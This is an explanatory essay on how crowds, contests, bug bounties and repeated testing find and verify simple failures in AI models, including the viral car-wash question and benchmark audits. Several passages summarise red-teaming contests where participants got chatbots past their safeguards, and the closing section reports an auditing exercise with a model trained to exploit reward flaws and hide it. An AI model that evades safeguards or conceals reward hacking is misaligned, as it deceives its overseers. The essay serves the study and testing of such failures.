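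A large group can find a failure even if each person in it is unlikely to. Suppose one person in 500 would ask a question that exposes a certain failure. A team of ten would have a 2% chance of including such a person, while the 2,244 people who entered the 2023 contest would have had a 99% chance (1 − 0.998^2,244). This calculation assumes that people choose their questions independently, which is doubtful if they have all read the same forum posts.

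### Paying for confident mistakes

Advertisers don't want their ads to appear beside hate speech, so some companies use a classifier to screen web pages. When the classifier passes a hateful page as harmless, usually nobody finds out. Random checks rarely catch these misses. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the classifier catches 95% of those pages. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 contain hate speech and the classifier misses one of them, so someone has to check all 20,000 to find it.

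In a 2011 workshop paper, *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to look for such mistakes instead. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, submitted the addresses of pages they thought the classifier would get wrong. They earned one cent for every five addresses, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each real mistake. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence, reaching the full amount for a page it had wrongly called harmless with 100% confidence. Borderline pages, which ordinary checks find anyway, earned little.

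The team needed several attempts to get the task right. At first, workers waited minutes or hours for a person to check each page, so they couldn't tell how well they were doing. When the team began showing the classifier's verdict immediately, many workers looked for the easiest mistakes to find, which were harmless pages it had flagged. Others submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The team therefore set up one task for hateful pages the classifier had passed and another for harmless pages it had flagged.

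For comparison, people also checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each level of classifier confidence. This finds more errors than a plain random sample. The workers still did better:

| Classifier | Pages from workers that exposed an error | Pages from the random sample that did |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | Over 25% | 16% |

A quarter of the errors that workers found were serious ones, in which the classifier was fully confident that a page was harmless.

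The table makes the workers look somewhat better than they were, because they saw the classifier's verdict before submitting a page and the 27% leaves out pages they tried and dropped. Cost per error would be a fairer comparison. The better evidence for using workers is that the two methods found different errors. A model trained on pages from one method did poorly on errors from the other. The workers' pages also had enough in common for a model to learn the pattern, so they probably came from failure regions rather than being isolated oddities.

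### When a crowd repeats itself

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a website where people try to write text that a model will misread but another person will not. Such errors are close to the definition of a simple failure. One task was to judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Some researchers considered this task solved, but 35% of the examples people wrote for it exposed a confirmed error.

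A crowd can keep up a high success rate without finding anything new. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), crowd workers tried to fool language models over 20 rounds, with 550 sentences in each. When the model stayed the same, they fooled it about as often in the last rounds as in the first. When the researchers updated the model as they went along, the success rate fell. The unchanged model still had errors to find after 11,000 sentences, but the workers may have been exposing the same few weaknesses repeatedly, since people who find a trick that earns money have good reason to reuse it.

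*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that people who write such tests may concentrate on a few of a model's properties. Kiela and colleagues raise the same concern. In their sentiment task, some workers had to invent a sentence, while others edited a sentence from a real review until it fooled the model. The edited sentences were more varied, which suggests that an evaluator can partly address the problem by giving each participant a different real question to start from.

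A few people may also do most of a crowd's work. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic hired 324 people in the United States to try to get chatbots to say harmful things. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attempts. The group was fairly uniform, too. Of the 115 who answered a survey, 82% were white, about two thirds had a degree and none was under 25.

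Most of these workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. They rated about 35% of their attempts as successful, so each success cost roughly $4 to $5.50. But reviewers often disagreed about which attempts had succeeded. Their agreement was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Reviewers should disagree less about simple failures, since two people who count the same list will nearly always get the same number.

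### Prizes for whole tests

Contest entrants can be asked to submit a complete test instead of a single error. Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize had to submit tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that each entry needed at least 300 examples, results from several sizes of GPT-3 and an argument for why the task mattered. The organizers then ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task that only exploited a quirk of GPT-3 would not win.

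Of 99 entries, 11 won $5,000 each. Many of the winning tasks are easy for people, and crowd workers agreed with the expected answers 98% to 100% of the time. One task asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake. Larger models were more likely to correct the mistake. Another task redefines a familiar symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and then asks a question that depends on the new value.

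The organizers had also offered five prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000, but awarded none of them, mainly because the entries did not show convincingly enough that failing the task would matter in the real world. Requiring this is sensible for a contest about dangerous trends, but it excludes most simple failures from the largest prizes, because a model that corrects a typo when told not to seldom causes harm.

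*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that the trend reversed on six of the 11 tasks, with performance recovering in models larger than those in the contest. But McKenzie and colleagues point out that even after this recovery, the larger models in that series still did worse than the small ones on the task with the spelling mistake.

### People look for what the contest rewards

DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, has held two large contests that are useful to compare. In 2023, participants had two and a half days to work through 21 challenges on leading chatbots. The participants included 220 community college students and others whom technology companies rarely consult early on, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. In some challenges, they tried to elicit ordinary errors. KQED reported that participants earned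 20 points for getting a chatbot to make false claims about a historical figure or event, and 50 points for getting it to show bias against a group of people.

Ordinary errors were the easiest to produce. ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76% of attempts to get faulty mathematics from the chatbots and 61% of attempts to get false geography. Getting the chatbots to break their own rules was much harder.

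CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the 2024 contest as less flashy and more procedural. Participants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and had to show that it fell short of its own documentation. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that the documentation deliberately claimed too much, including that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model. Evidence that OLMo couldn't count might therefore have qualified.

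Most participants tried to get harmful output past the safeguards instead. McGregor and colleagues attribute this to the audience, since people go to DEF CON to learn how to defeat controls. The two contests also used different models and scoring, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, the comparison suggests that hackers will find wrong sums when asked to, but mostly won't look for them otherwise.

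One participant in 2024, a policy researcher, read OLMo's documentation closely and noticed that it seemed to promise legal advice. The model readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The developers changed the documentation to rule out this use.

More recent contests have mostly been about security and harm. Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, held one on AI agents with the UK's AI Security Institute, and participants repeatedly got every model to misbehave in every way on the contest's list. Singapore's communications regulator, IMDA, started a contest in 2024 because most red teaming had a Western focus, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024). People from nine Asian countries looked for harmful stereotypes in English and in regional languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the next round, in which over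 80 people from 14 countries tested whether AI applications leak data. Recruiting by language would suit a search for simple failures very well, but none of these contests would have accepted a model miscounting a list as a valid find.

The contest that Google launched with Humanity's First Exam on November 24, 2026 is an exception. It asks the public for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Rojas reports that it runs until December 15 and offers $50,000 in merchandise from Kaggle, the host website, as prizes. The organizers expect to use winning questions in later versions of the exam. The contest can show which kinds of simple failure remain, but not how common they are, because people enter only questions that the models got wrong.

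These figures are for the older exercises. The figures for the 2023 contest come from the organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, and from OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, which describes the prize.

| Exercise | Size | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynabench, four tasks | 267,930 examples | About $1 per example in one earlier project that it built on | 33% to 44% exposed a confirmed error |
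| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 entries | $55,000 | 11 winning tasks |
| Anthropic's paid crowd | 324 people, 38,961 attempts | Mostly $1.50 to $1.90 per attempt | About 35% successful, by the workers' own rating |
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 people, 6,384 submissions | A graphics processor for winners | 2,702 accepted |
| DEF CON 2024 | 495 people, 200 reports | $7,400 | Several changes to the model's documentation |

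The results measure different things, so they don't show which exercise was the best value. Most are counts of successful attempts rather than separate failures. To find out what a crowd added, an organizer can group the accepted entries by failure and count the groups missing from the evaluator's own list.

### Failures in ordinary use

People who only want to finish an assignment will run into different failures from people who enter a contest to make a model fail. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) introduces a free browser extension for reporting these everyday failures. The user describes what they wanted from a ChatGPT conversation and how it went, gives a rating from 1 to 5, and attaches a link to the conversation.

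In a two-week trial, 26 students submitted 206 reports, of which 194 were usable. Their only payment was a raffle for six $50 gift cards. The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, yet in 45 conversations (23%) the student's comments or rating showed that they hadn't got what they wanted. One student rated a long conversation 4 but commented that about 10% of the answers were inaccurate. An evaluator who saw only the ratings would have counted that conversation as a success.

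The most common problem was that ChatGPT misunderstood the request, which happened in 15 conversations. Only seven failures were factual errors that the student had noticed, and there were probably others that nobody noticed. Few of the 45 look like simple failures. In one that comes close, the model failed to recognize that a passage in quotation marks was a quotation.

Conversations with more than one exchange failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% of those with a single exchange. An evaluator who has thousands of conversations and no user reports could therefore start with the longer ones. Difficult tasks also take more exchanges, so this will turn up many failures that aren't simple. The students chose which conversations to report, so the 23% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails.

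Social media users are a much larger, unorganized crowd. They have found many simple failures, including those that Google's researchers collected to start their exam and wrong answers to a widely shared question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Evaluators can search these posts with very little effort, and the posts cover uses that no contest would list.

People share funny failures, so a model's absurd answer about a car wash gets attention, while a line the model drops from an expense claim probably doesn't. Posts also tend to leave out the model's version, its settings and the number of attempts. Once a question becomes famous, thousands of people repeat it, and developers may train on it. Evaluators should therefore treat a popular post as a hint about where to search, and write new questions of the same kind.

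### How a bug bounty works

A contest ends after a few days or weeks, while a bug bounty can stay open for years. The organizer has to decide which flaws count (the scope) and how much to pay for each, and needs people to sort the real reports from the rest (triage).

Bug bounties can cover more than security. In 2021 Twitter offered prizes of up to $3,500 for evidence of bias in the program that cropped users' photos. The winner showed that the program favoured faces that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned, a result that people can understand without technical training.

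The 2024 contest at DEF CON worked like a small bounty, and its panel had to change the payment rules partway through. At first the panel accepted only systematic flaws, with evidence from many prompts. Many participants sent a single striking answer and were frustrated when the panel rejected it. The panel then offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. People soon started mass-producing single prompts that all got past the safeguards in similar ways, so at the end of the first day the panel stopped paying $50 for those.

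The small payments were still useful. One security engineer learned to document systematic failures and won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. The panel believed the engineer would not have persisted without the small payments. McGregor and colleagues recommend keeping a small reward for single examples but limiting how many the vendor will pay for.

Paying two prices would also work well for simple failures. A single list that Qwen 2.5-32B miscounts might earn $50. A report that the model fails on lists of common words with an odd number of items, eleven or more, might earn $500 if it includes twenty lists of each length as evidence, because it would show the developer where the failure region is.

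To save time, the panel checked each report quickly and fully reviewed only those that passed. The most common reason for rejection was that a report only gave another example of a known kind of failure. The contest's software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could try a question fifty times and report only the three wrong answers.

### Why newcomers find more

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied the rewards from 35 public bounties on HackerOne, a website that runs them for companies. They asked how long it pays a hunter, as people who look for bugs are called, to stay with one program. They defined the expected payoff at the kth find as

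expected payoff = (how often hunters reach a kth find) × (total reward by then)

Within a single program, the frequency fell in proportion to k^−1.85, while the total reward grew as k^1.40. The expected payoff was therefore proportional to k^−0.45. When the researchers added up each hunter's finds across all programs, it grew slowly instead, as k^0.19. With the first find set to 1, this gives:

| Number of finds | Frequency, one program | Total reward, one program | Expected payoff, one program | Expected payoff, all programs |
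|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 2.6 | 0.73 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.48 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 25 | 0.35 | 1.55 |

Later finds paid more, but not enough to make up for how rarely hunters made them. Hunters therefore did better by switching programs, and many did. Each new program that opened in a given month was associated with about one fewer report to each existing program.

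Maillart and colleagues attribute the falling returns to each hunter's skills and way of thinking, which are hard to change. Once a hunter has found the bugs that these suit, further ones are much harder to find. A newcomer brings different skills and a different way of thinking. The number of bugs found in a program rose slightly faster than the number of hunters, so a program with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many bugs found (2^1.10).

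This evidence has some gaps. Popular programs may attract more hunters because they have more bugs, so adding hunters to a small program might not have the same effect. The data also don't show how long anyone searched, or whether a hunter stopped out of boredom or ran out of ideas. And the bugs were security flaws in ordinary software, which take skill to find.

The explanation should still apply to simple failures, perhaps more strongly, because almost anyone can look for them without training. An evaluator with money for 100 hours of testing would probably get more from 100 people for an hour each than from five people for twenty hours each. The rate of new finds fell to about 40% of its first-week level by the tenth week of a program, so several short rounds with new people may work better than one long one. Maillart and colleagues similarly advise companies to put effort into recruiting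 new hunters instead of keeping the successful ones.

### Reporting a simple failure to an AI company

Someone who finds a simple failure in a commercial model will probably not earn a bounty for it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. The programs that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run for outside researchers all cover vulnerabilities, which security professionals define as conditions that could lead to harm, such as a way to steal data. OpenAI has a separate form for safety incidents, and Google sends complaints about harmful content through other channels. A miscount of eleven words fits none of these categories unless it helps an attacker or harms someone.

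These limits are understandable. A security team can fix a data leak within days, but a counting error may not be fixed until the next model. A company that paid $50 for every wrong answer would also receive more reports than it could read. But the limits leave the people most likely to notice simple failures with no reason to report them carefully, and posting a joke on social media takes less effort.

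Even researchers who find a serious flaw have trouble reporting it. Many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The forms range from 7 fields to 53, and only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Most forms have a field for the model's name but not for details that developers need, such as the version and whether the person used a website or another company's product. There is also little evidence that AI companies pass reports on to competitors. This matters for simple failures because different models often have the same ones. Three leading models, for example, all failed the question about a library shelf.

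Building on a 2025 paper on outside flaw reporting, Longpre and colleagues created a free form called FLARE-AI that accepts flaws of every kind. It has six required fields and can send one report to several developers and databases at once. People filing a report state whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could misuse it, but they can answer no to both, so a counting error would qualify. Longpre's team consulted 49 experts on the design but has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

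Making reports easier to send also makes triage harder, especially now that AI can write a convincing report in seconds. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a free data-transfer tool built into a great many devices, stopped paying for security reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, blamed the time the team was losing to worthless reports, many of them written by AI. If one report in twenty is real and each takes half an hour to check, reviewers spend ten hours for every real flaw they find.

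A bounty for simple failures should handle this better. A program can run each submitted question on the model and discard it if the model answers as the sender says it should. An untrained person can then check each of the rest in under a minute. If one report in twenty is real, finding each real failure would take at most twenty minutes of unskilled work.

### A bounty for simple failures

An evaluator could adapt the payment rule from *Beat the Machine* for a bug bounty. Chat models seldom give a reliable confidence score, but the evaluator can use their own confidence instead. Before the bounty opens, they list abilities and the probability that the model will pass a basic test of each. A confirmed failure then pays $100 times that probability. If the evaluator was 99% sure that the model could count short lists, a failure there pays $99. If they gave the model a 40% chance of reading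 analogue clocks, a failure there pays $40. A failure at an ability that isn't on the list pays the full $100, because the evaluator hadn't thought of it.

Under this rule, the largest payments go to the failures that the evaluator was least likely to find, however trivial they look. Only the first report of each failure should earn the full amount, or people will submit many versions of the same one. The evaluator should also keep the list private until the bounty closes, because people could search it for the abilities where a failure pays most, and because people who have read someone else's list tend to overlook what it leaves out. No study has tested this combination of rules, so a first round should be small.

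## Checking that a reported failure is real

A crowd, a fuzzer or an AI test writer will report some failures that aren't real. The model may have slipped once, the question may have two right answers, or the answer key may be wrong. An evaluator can run six checks, starting with the cheapest:

| Check | Drop the claim if | Narrow the claim if |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run about 20 times with the same model version, settings and instructions | The error never comes back | It comes back only sometimes: give the rate |
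| Reword the question, and remove any doubt about its meaning | A clear wording cures it | Only some wordings fail: say which |
| Verify the answer key and the grading | The key or the grader was wrong | Some items are faulty: remove them and score again |
| Give people the same item | People do no better than the model | Many people also get it wrong: report both rates |
| Test several models | – | Only some fail: name them, with versions |
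| Look for the boundary of the failure region | – | The error stops somewhere: say where |

The last two checks can't refute a report, because a failure in one model on a few inputs is still a failure.

### One run and ten runs

In February 2026 a question spread on social media. A person wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to a Mastodon user who tried it on four chatbots, all of which recommended walking.

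Opper, a company that gives developers access to many AI models through one service, put the question to 53 models. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 11 of them chose "drive" on a single run. Opper then asked each model ten more times:

| Right answers in ten runs | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

Repeating the test hardly changed the overall share of right answers, which was 21% on the single run and 20% over the 530 later runs. Wunderlich writes that the results got worse, but this is true only of the stricter measure, pass^k with k = 10, which requires a model to be right all ten times. The repeats mostly showed which models had been lucky or unlucky on the single run. Perplexity's Sonar was right on that run but wrong on all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 was wrong at first and then right on six of ten.

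Ten correct runs don't rule out a reported error, because a model that makes the error a quarter of the time will still get ten in a row right about 6% of the time. If the error doesn't recur in 20 runs, its true rate is probably below 14%, so the evaluator can set the report aside as unconfirmed but can't say the error never happens.

The repeat test also has to use the original instructions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result. On its own, this instruction produced the correct answer, "drive", in all 20 runs and in all 100 runs of a further check. When the same instruction was placed inside two longer, product-style prompts, the model answered "drive" in none of 20 runs with one and six of 20 with the other. An evaluator who leaves out a product's instructions may therefore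 fail to reproduce an error that the product's users see.

### Was the question unclear?

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a social media user who called the question a "stupid and unclear example". The complaint has some merit, because the wording leaves open where the car is and people seldom ask questions with obvious answers. A listener might suppose the car is already at the car wash, in which case walking makes sense. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking there and then driving the car through the wash. Wunderlich objects that the car is at home, but the question doesn't say so.

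If ambiguity caused the failure, stating the car's location should fix it. Jo tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a distance of 100 metres. The model chose "drive" in none of 20 runs without extra information, and in six of 20 when the instructions added that the user was at home with the car parked in the driveway. Ambiguity may explain part of the failure, but the model was still wrong 70% of the time when none remained. In Opper's test, the models mostly cited the short distance, the fuel saved and the environment as their reasons, which also counts against the ambiguity objection.

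The model had the relevant knowledge. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, it corrected itself in 19 of the 20 original runs, although that question gives a strong hint. Telling the model to state the task before answering raised its score to 17 of 20, even though this gave it no new facts.

### When the test is wrong

Grading can go wrong even when the right answer is obvious. Jo's first scoring program looked for the words "walk" and "drive". The model usually discussed both, so the program marked those answers as ambiguous and gave every version of the prompt a score of zero. Reading ten answers by hand is enough to catch a mistake like this.

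On expert questions, mistakes in the test are harder to see. In September 2026 a team led from Yale published a check of six widely used physics benchmarks by specialists in each subfield, who found flaws in all six. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, sorted 308 apparent errors by cause:

| Cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark: a wrong reference answer, or an unclear or incomplete question | 194 | 63% |
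| The grader, which rejected a right answer | 95 | 31% |
| The model | 19 | 6% |

On one question, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6). The automatic grader gave no credit, although this equals the reference answer, √6P/18. Another question left out a convention, and its two possible readings gave energies that differed by a factor of four.

The 63% is not the share of all physics questions that are flawed, because for four of the benchmarks the auditors examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and faulty answer keys are more common among those. For the other two, the team had no original grades for individual questions, so it couldn't count grader errors. Excluding these two lowers the benchmarks' share to 57%.

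Correcting the tests raised the scores a lot. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, though some of that gain may come from the team dropping 86 of the 202 questions. The comparison is more direct on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter questions, because experts repaired 29 and dropped only one. The score there rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

So some reported failures are caused by faults in the test. The audit also made the real failures easier to see, and a few of them are close to simple failures. On one question, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128. The correct answer was their sum, but in all four attempts the model added their reciprocals instead.

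### What people answer

Opper also checked the claim that people would fail the car wash question. Another company, Rapidata, showed the question to about 10,000 people with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich had expected far more people to choose it. Only seven of the 53 models did better than the people surveyed.

Some participants probably tapped a button without reading. But random tapping is right half the time, so if every careful reader chose "drive", 57% of participants would have had to tap at random to produce this result. Some people likely read the question and got it wrong. Rapidata could have estimated the share of random tapping by including a control question, such as whether a car is heavier than a shoe.

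People do better when they are more careful. For *The Model Says Walk* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 everyday scenarios with a similar hidden requirement, and their trained raters gave the right answer 96.5% of the time. This figure is somewhat inflated because the team kept only scenarios on which the raters largely agreed.

The human result should narrow the claim. GPT-5 chose "drive" in seven of ten runs, about as often as people did, so its errors are poor evidence of a failure that people don't share. The 33 models that never chose "drive" are stronger evidence.

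### How newer models do

Some models still fail on the viral wording, although Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, said that it no longer works because models have since learned it. In a later, undated poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, chose "walk" and 12 chose "drive".

New questions of the same kind are a better test. Li and colleagues ran their scenarios on ten models in July 2026. When an object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash, the models chose the right action 73% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 was right on only 47% of such questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 got them all right.

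*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but went along with the request in 44% of cases. These rates are weak evidence of how models perform in everyday use, because the team selected questions that a strong model had failed and rewrote the ones it passed. Neither study tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

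### Finding where the failure stops

To find the boundary, an evaluator changes one thing at a time until the error disappears. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open-weight models. At each distance they calculated

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is positive when the model favours walking. Six of the seven favoured walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

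If the car wash is too far away for a reasonable walk, a right answer doesn't show that the model took the car into account. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll that put the car wash 8,500 metres away got 44 of 46 votes for driving. The explanation Amazon's Nova Lite gave for its vote was that such a long walk would be tiring and slow.

Li and colleagues therefore ran the same distances for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is near. The car wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee shop curve but was lower by a roughly constant amount. The need to bring the car pushed the models towards driving but did not determine their answers. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, got the car wash right because it hardly favoured walking anywhere. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was only +0.9, and the car wash lowered scores by about 2.5, so its car wash score at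 that distance was around −1.6. In Opper's test, which used a different answer format, the same model chose "drive" just once in ten runs.

An evaluator can also remove the hidden requirement and see whether the answer changes. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card should walk. This differs from an invariance test, since here the answer ought to change. Each of Li and colleagues' 100 scenarios has such a partner, and they score a model by subtraction:

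selectivity = P(cautious choice when needed) − P(cautious choice when not needed)

The cautious choice, such as driving, is the one that meets the hidden requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, GPT-5.4 scored 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and the human raters scored about 0.87. Opus never missed a requirement, but it sometimes made the cautious choice when there was none.

The pairs also exposed a grading error. When the team gave an AI judge the hidden requirement as background for both versions, the judge rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions without the requirement.

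These checks narrow the claim that AI lacks common sense to a more useful one, that many models overlook the need to bring an object along when the destination is nearby.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a more dramatic failure in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes, with 25 attempts at each size. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, and near that point the models also began to reason less.

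One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks (31 moves) and began to fail at eight (255 moves). Giving the models the solution method did not help.

In another puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for all groups of four or more pairs. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in such a boat, so the models had received zeros on unsolvable puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirmed this. With six pairs, there are only 2¹³ = 8,192 ways to place twelve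 people and a boat on two banks, so a short program could have found the mistake in about a second.

Lawsen also argued that long answers hit output limits. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks need roughly 41,000 tokens, but 13 need 82,000, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. However, eight disks need only about 2,600, and Lawsen conceded that most models failed well before the limit. Lawsen thought these models cut their answers short, and one model's output did break off with a remark about not making the answer too long. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut off, so the limit was not the main cause of the failures.

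When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models did very well, though in only a few trials. This shows that they could express the method as code, but not that they could carry it out by hand, which Shojaee and colleagues had tested.

In the Tower of Hanoi, as in long counting tasks, small errors add up and can look like a collapse in ability. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time solves the puzzle with five disks in 86% of attempts, with eight in 28%, and with ten in under 1%. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks and only after move 100 with ten.

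The river crossings with six or more pairs have to be excluded, which removes much of the evidence for a general collapse of reasoning. Two narrower findings still hold. The models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long sequences of moves, even when given the method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves.

### Dismissing a real failure

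An evaluator who has seen many false reports may start to reject true ones. The easiest way to reject one is to call the question a trick. Danilevsky asked what the point was of making a model give a wrong answer, since you can do the same to a person. Chris Hay, also at IBM, said that the models failing the car wash question were typically small or had their reasoning switched off. Hay may be partly right about the settings, but many people use a model's default settings, as Opper's test did.

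If a model fails a question only because it is a trick, the model should do well on a plain one. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, someone is going across the street to have new tyres put on their car and wonders whether to walk there. The question had never gone viral, and the team included it only because at least four of five raters agreed on the answer. On average, the ten models answered "drive" only 46% of the time.

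Anyone who wants to dismiss a report should first have to write a plain version of the question and run it 20 times. If the model passes, the evaluator can close the report and save the question to rerun when someone reports a similar failure.

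## Comparing search methods and estimating what they miss

A search method's recall is the share of a model's failures that it finds. Nobody can calculate recall just from the failures a method finds, because the total is unknown. Suppose one method finds 40 failures in a model and another finds 25. Their recall is 80% and 50% if the model has 50 failures in all, but only 8% and 5% if it has 500.

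Success rates have the same limitation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who automated their attacks on language models solved more security challenges than people who worked by hand (69.5% against 47.6%). But the participants chose their own approach, so the more skilled ones may have been more likely to automate. And solving a challenge takes only one successful attack, so the success rate doesn't measure how many other attacks would have worked.

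To measure a search method's recall, an evaluator needs a system whose failures are already known. This can be a program with a documented list of faults, or a model with seeded failures, which someone has planted to test whether the method finds them.

### How many known errors testers find

Software researchers have measured recall this way since the 1970s. In Glenford Myers's 1978 experiment, *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, 59 highly experienced professionals tested a small program using seven methods. Burke's *the best ways to find bugs in your code* apparently describes the same experiment. The program had 15 known bugs, the average tester found five, and nobody found more than nine.

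The testers' results varied enormously, and different methods were good at catching different errors. The most effective methods, judged by errors found and cost, had two people test the program separately and then pool their findings. We would expect roughly this, because if two people each have an independent one-in-three chance of finding each error, together they find 56% of the errors on average (1 − (2/3)²), or about eight of 15.

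Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, gave 74 people programs to test, 32 of them professionals from NASA and one of its contractors. The four programs contained 34 known faults. Each person tested three programs and used a different technique on each:

- reading the code without running it;
- testing the program against its specification without seeing the code;
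- writing tests that together run every statement in the code.

The professionals found about 1.2 more faults per program by reading than with the other techniques, although they had mostly tested from specifications before. In one group of students, reading and specification testing tied for first, and in the other group all three techniques did about equally well.

The techniques also caught different kinds of fault. Reading was best at finding mismatches between parts of a program. Running every statement is a poor way to notice missing code. In 44% of cases, people who tried to run every statement found no faults of omission, in which the programmer had left something out. The tests ran 97% of the statements on average, but people whose tests ran more statements did not find more faults.

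Someone testing a chat model is in much the same position as Basili and Selby's specification testers, but usually has no specification. People who ran tests in that study noticed only 70.3% of the faults visible in their own output. The professionals also estimated what share of the faults they had found. The code readers' estimates matched their real scores fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79, but the specification testers' estimates showed no correlation. An evaluator's feeling of having found most of a model's failures may therefore be very weak evidence that they have.

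AI searchers also miss a lot. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), ten models looked for 95 known security flaws in software. The best, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 in four passes. On average, a single pass found 68% of what the same model found in four. One pass each by the four leading models would find about 68 flaws, hardly more than GPT-5.6 luna's 65. But twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while GPT-5.6 luna's four passes cost $128.

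AI had already found every flaw in that test. The test therefore leaves out any flaw that AI cannot find, so these models' recall for security flaws in general is probably lower.

Searchers may also stop too soon. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), models examined files containing one to nine known flaws. In one set of results, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws when each file had one and 39% when each had nine. When a file had nine flaws, models typically reported three or four. An evaluator who asks a model to list failures should therefore ask for more after the first answer.

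### Planting hidden behaviours in models

Researchers have also planted behaviours in language models and asked others to find them. In a 2025 exercise led by Samuel Marks, teams examined a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward and conceal that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise.

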